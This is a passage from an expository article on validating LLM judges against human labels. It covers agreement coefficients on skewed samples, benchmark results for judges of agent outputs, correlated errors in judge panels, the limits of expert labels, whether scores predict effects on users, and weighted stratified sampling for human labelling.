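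Zhao and colleagues avoid kappa on skewed samples for this reason. They report raw agreement, PABAK and Gwet's AC1 instead. PABAK assumes that both verdicts are equally likely by chance, while AC1 assumes little chance agreement when one verdict dominates. For the table above, PABAK is 0.84 and AC1 is 0.91. Both values correctly show that the judge is seldom wrong overall, but they would give false reassurance to a developer who needs the judge to find failures. Publishing the four counts is better than choosing a coefficient. The counts also show when a sample has too few failures for any coefficient to be informative about them.

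Averaging agreement across criteria can also hide the criteria on which agreement is weak. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) studied chatbot replies to people with psychosis. Its three judges had overall kappas of 0.56 to 0.75 against a human consensus, but kappas on individual criteria ranged from 0.34 to 1.00.

### How well current judges match careful labels

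The largest direct test of verdicts on individual rubric items for AI agents' work is RuVerBench, from *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* Each of its 2,458 cases pairs an agent's output with one yes-or-no item; 1,615 cases concern research reports and 843 concern logs of coding agents. Two groups of people independently labelled every case, agreed on 90.4% of them (kappa 0.81), and settled the rest by rechecking the evidence.

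The benchmark scores judges by balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity), so doubling the score and subtracting 100% gives J. These are some of the 18 judges:

| Judge | Research reports | J | Coding logs | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7% | 0.89 | 86.5% | 0.73 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2% | 0.84 | 84.3% | 0.69 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 0.83 | 85.0% | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 0.83 | 89.4% | 0.79 |
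| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.9% | 0.78 | 77.1% | 0.54 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1% | 0.76 | 71.6% | 0.43 |
| Human labellers | 94.5% | 0.89 | 90.5% | 0.81 |

The best judges were about as accurate as the human labellers, even though the final labels were based on the labellers' verdicts. Coding logs were harder to judge, probably because they average 49,400 tokens, compared with 7,100 for the reports. If a judge's error rates were the same in both conditions, a true difference of 10 points would appear as about 9 points with Gemini on reports, but only 4 with Qwen3.5-9B on coding logs.

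Items in ordinary rubrics may be harder to judge than the benchmark's, because about 6% of the original items were removed as ambiguous or impossible to verify. These included items that called for a subjective preference or combined several conditions. Accuracy also varied by type of item. On research reports, GPT-5.4 scored 95.1% on format items and 86.4% on logic items.

The leading judges made different kinds of mistakes. On coding logs, GPT-5.4 was strict and often applied a conditional requirement when its condition had not arisen. Gemini and Claude were more permissive and sometimes overlooked missing steps. In the running example, a judge making GPT-5.4's mistake would fail a response on item 7 (the risks of a recommended drug) although the response recommended no drug, which would penalise the new system prompt for working as intended.

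RuVerBench also gives a reason to judge items in separate calls, although doing so brought little benefit in the earlier tests on shorter material. Every judge tested lost accuracy on coding logs when given four or five items per call, often by more than 10 points. On research reports, the changes were small and mixed.

Dong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-ValueBench*, compared a judge's scores with those of human raters. Their benchmark gives agents tasks in which two values conflict, such as care and loyalty, and scores the agents' behaviour from 0 to 2 on each item. Three psychologists scored 100 agent runs without seeing the judge's scores or knowing which model had acted. The human and judge scores matched exactly on 91.8% of 1,080 items. Nearly all the disagreements were by one level, and in the most common kind the judge gave full credit (2) to an item that the human scored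 as partly met (1).

Part of that leniency may come from the instructions, because the psychologists had to give the lower defensible score when in doubt. Some of the disagreement may also come from inconsistency in the judge, which gave the same score in all five repeat runs on only 94.8% of items. Dong and colleagues don't report kappa for the items, so it is unclear how much of the 91.8% agreement could be due to chance.

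The average error was 0.09 on the two-point range, so excess credit could raise a condition's score by at most about 4.5% of the scale. Whether that matters depends on the size of the difference between conditions. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared eight models with and without an assigned role, such as cardiologist. Assigning a role lowered compliance with explicit instructions, which a program checked, by 17 to 30 points. It changed a judge's score for avoiding unsupported specifics by −2.45 to +0.91 points. A judge with the error rate in *Agent-ValueBench* could still detect a change as large as the drop in compliance. If the judge's errors fell mainly on one condition, they could account for the smaller changes.

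Agreement with human raters is weaker evidence when the raters see the judge's answer first. For *PsycheMME* (2026), a benchmark of social understanding in videos, five psychology experts reviewed the judge's labels and justifications and endorsed 90.1% of its decisions. That is close to the 91.8% in *Agent-ValueBench*, but a plausible justification can persuade a reviewer who would have chosen a different label on their own. Agreement also depends on how ambiguous cases are counted. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026), a method for testing agents, reports kappas of 0.84 to 0.92 after counting every ambiguous case as agreement with the judge.

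### Different judges, same mistakes

Researchers often use several judges in the hope that their errors will cancel. Suppose three judges are each wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong only 10.4% of the time:

$$3 \times 0.2^2 \times 0.8 + 0.2^3 = 0.104$$

If they all make the same errors, the vote is still wrong 20% of the time.

Rao and Callison-Burch tested how far models' errors overlap in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, using 5,003 verdicts from nine sets of human ratings. They compared three language models with two "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer without writing any reasoning. They expected the two designs to make different errors.

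The table gives the agreement among one decision model, Jev, and the three language models on the seven sets with ordered scales. It uses a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones:

| Material rated | Judges with one another | Judges with human labels | One rater with the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language learners' essays | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Single chatbot turns | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
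| Whole chatbot dialogues | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Assistant replies | 0.66 | 0.31 | not available |
| Long answers to questions | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Chat about a topic | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chat in a persona | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

A researcher who validated one judge against another would therefore overestimate, on every set, how well the judge agrees with human raters. Noise in the human labels may explain part of the gap, since on four of the six sets with several raters, the judges agreed with the labels better than a single rater agreed with the other raters.

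Rao and Callison-Burch then took Jev's 12 most confident wrong verdicts from each set, 84 in total. The three language models repeated Jev's wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts (96.0%), compared with an expected 50.3% if the errors had been independent. For the other decision model, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. More expensive models from the same companies repeated nearly as many wrong answers, and no panel that took the judges' median verdict was significantly more accurate than the best single judge.

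RuVerBench's results are more encouraging for factual items. Among Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, the average overlap between two judges' errors was 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding logs. If overlap means the errors both judges made as a share of the errors either made, and both made equally many, then each judge shared about 28% and 34% of its errors with the other. Judges this accurate would share fewer errors if their errors were independent, but a panel could still help. RuVerBench tested repeated votes by the same judge, and most of the benefit came within three to five votes.

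One lenient judge can also raise a panel's average score. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *aipsy-judge*, had three models judge 3,000 chatbot messages from mental-health, companion and coaching conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked 30.8% of the relevant messages as failures of crisis handling, and Gemini 2.5 Flash marked 9.7%. On a scale from 0 to 5, Gemini's crisis scores averaged 1.89 points above a psychologist's. In an equal average of three judges, Gemini's difference alone would raise the panel's score by 0.63 points. Adding judges still makes a conclusion depend less on one model's preferences, which is why Anand recommended it, but it doesn't replace human labels.

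### When people disagree with one another

The psychologist in Keeman and Keeman's study worked for their lab and helped design the rubric. Comparing the judge with one expert can't separate the judge's errors from the expert's own habits, even if the expert applies the rubric consistently. Keeman and Keeman therefore treat their results as showing a direction, not a validated level of accuracy.

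Borgohain and Mariathas point out that 94.1% of the cases in HealthBench's test of its grader have exactly two physicians, so most disagreements are ties with no majority view. No physician graded the same case twice, so it is impossible to tell how often two physicians disagreed because they held different views and how often because one of them would have answered differently on another day.

On ordered scales, the way human ratings are rounded can decide whether a judge looks biased. On the learners' essays, 46.8% of the average human ratings fell exactly halfway between two levels. One decision model scored the essays 0.46 levels too low compared with labels rounded up, 0.23 too low compared with the unrounded average, and almost exactly right compared with labels rounded down. Rao and Callison-Burch also found that, in datasets with several raters, the raters had split on 62 of Jev's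 72 most confident errors, so some of those verdicts may be minority opinions rather than mistakes.

A majority label can also hide an effect of the condition. Suppose five people judge whether a response presents a diagnosis as certain. Three pass the original response, and all five pass the response written with the new system prompt. The majority label is "pass" both times, but the share of people who passed the response rose from 60% to 100%. For an item that depends on judgement, like this one, a developer should keep the share. For an item with a factual answer, such as whether a dose is correct, it makes more sense for experts to recheck the evidence and settle on one label.

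The judge's agreement with people can be measured against people's agreement with each other. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), five experts checked the judges' scores for validity, among other things. The kappa between the judge and the experts' combined label was 0.82, and the kappas between pairs of experts ranged from 0.82 to 0.91. The judge's kappa is at the bottom of the human range, even though the comparison favours the judge, because a label combined from five experts is less noisy than one expert's opinion.

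### From agreement on responses to effects on users

Even perfect agreement with experts wouldn't show that a change helps users. Schultzberg distinguishes four levels at which a score can be valid:

| Level | What must hold | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Single outputs | The judge agrees with people about a response | Human labels |
| Rankings of systems | The judge ranks different models as people do | Benchmark scores set against human preferences |
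| Within users | The score accounts for the change's effect on each user's outcome | Score and outcome for the same users |
| Effects of changes | Changes that raise the score more also improve outcomes more | Many past changes with both effects measured |

In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) had five models interpret excerpts from interviews with teachers. The judge's scores broadly followed human ratings of the models but often diverged from them on single excerpts. The evidence about how the models rank is limited, because people rated only 12 responses per model, each to a different excerpt.

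A judge's success at ranking different models is weak evidence that it can measure the effects of small changes to one model. Schultzberg constructs an example with two groups of changes, where the judged effect is unrelated to the real effect within each group. Because one group has much higher averages on both measures, the judged effects explain 81% of the variation in real effects when the groups are pooled ($R^2 = 0.81$). Similarly, a judge can separate weak models from strong ones and still be useless for choosing between two system prompts.

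Validity within users doesn't guarantee the fourth level either. In another constructed case, every change raises the judge's score, and within each experiment the score fully accounts for the outcome. But users do better with higher-scoring responses in half the experiments and worse in the other half, so a higher score doesn't indicate whether the next change will help.

Schultzberg tried the fourth level on real data from Upworthy, a media site that showed readers different headlines for the same article. After exclusions, 183 headline changes remained. GPT-4o-mini rated each headline five times, from 0 to 100, and the real outcome was the share of readers who clicked. Noise in both measurements makes a relationship look weaker than it is:

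$$R^2_{\text{observed}} \approx r_S\, r_Y\, R^2$$

Here $r_S$ and $r_Y$ are the reliabilities of the judged and real effects, the share of each effect's variance that reflects true differences between changes. They were 0.93 and 0.74, so the measurements were fairly precise. After correction for noise, $R^2$ was 0.023. Under Schultzberg's release rule, a new headline would have had to raise the judge's score by 134 points, more than the 100-point scale allows, before the risk that it would not increase clicks fell to 10%.

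This is weak evidence against judges in general, because the judge wasn't asked to rate the headlines' appeal. Schultzberg had it rate how clearly a headline told readers what they would get, without holding back the point to make them click. A headline that gives away the point may attract fewer clicks. The test shows that a precise score can fail to predict an outcome it wasn't designed to measure. A judge rating appeal might have predicted clicks better.

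The level the health developer needs depends on the claim. Human labels from both conditions can show whether the new system prompt produces responses that people would score higher on the rubric. To claim that users make safer decisions, the developer has to measure those decisions or have a record of similar changes. Such a record must be long. When Schultzberg simulated release rules based on 100 past changes, one in five rules exceeded its 5% limit on harmful or useless releases.

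### Choosing which responses people should label

When a rubric item nearly always passes, a random sample contains few failures. A developer can find more by sampling the judge's passes and fails separately.

Suppose people label all 50 responses that the judge failed in the table of 1,000 above, and 150 of the 950 that it passed. They would find 10 real failures among the fails and about 6 among the labelled passes. Those 150 passes represent 950, so the 6 missed failures represent about 38, and the judge caught about 10 of 48 failures, or 21%. Counting every label equally would give 10 of 16, or 63%, which is far too high. Each label therefore needs a weight equal to the size of its group divided by the number labelled, here 950/150 for the passes and 1 for the fails. Corrections such as PPI++ need these weights too.

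The estimate of the judge's specificity is still rough. With 6 failures in 150 passes, the 95% interval runs from about 11% to 36%. Labelling more passes would narrow it. The developer can concentrate on passes that a second judge rejects, as long as the estimate weights them as a separate group. The developer also needs to label a sample of the passes that both judges accept, because both may miss the same failures.

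The developer should repeat this in each condition, using the same prompts. At least two people should label each response independently, without seeing the condition or the judge's verdict, and the developer should keep each person's labels.

For a conditional item, people and the judge should record whether the item applied before deciding whether the response met it. In the earlier example, the model recommended a drug on 20 of 100 prompts with the new system prompt and on 80 without it. Suppose everyone counts item 7 as met when a response recommends no drug, and the judge is right about the risks in only half of the responses that do recommend one. The judge then agrees with people on 90% of responses with the system prompt (80 automatic agreements and 10 others) and 60% without it. Recording whether the item applied would let the developer measure agreement on only the responses that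 recommend a drug. That agreement would be 50% in both conditions, so the developer would know that the judge can't be trusted on item 7 in either.
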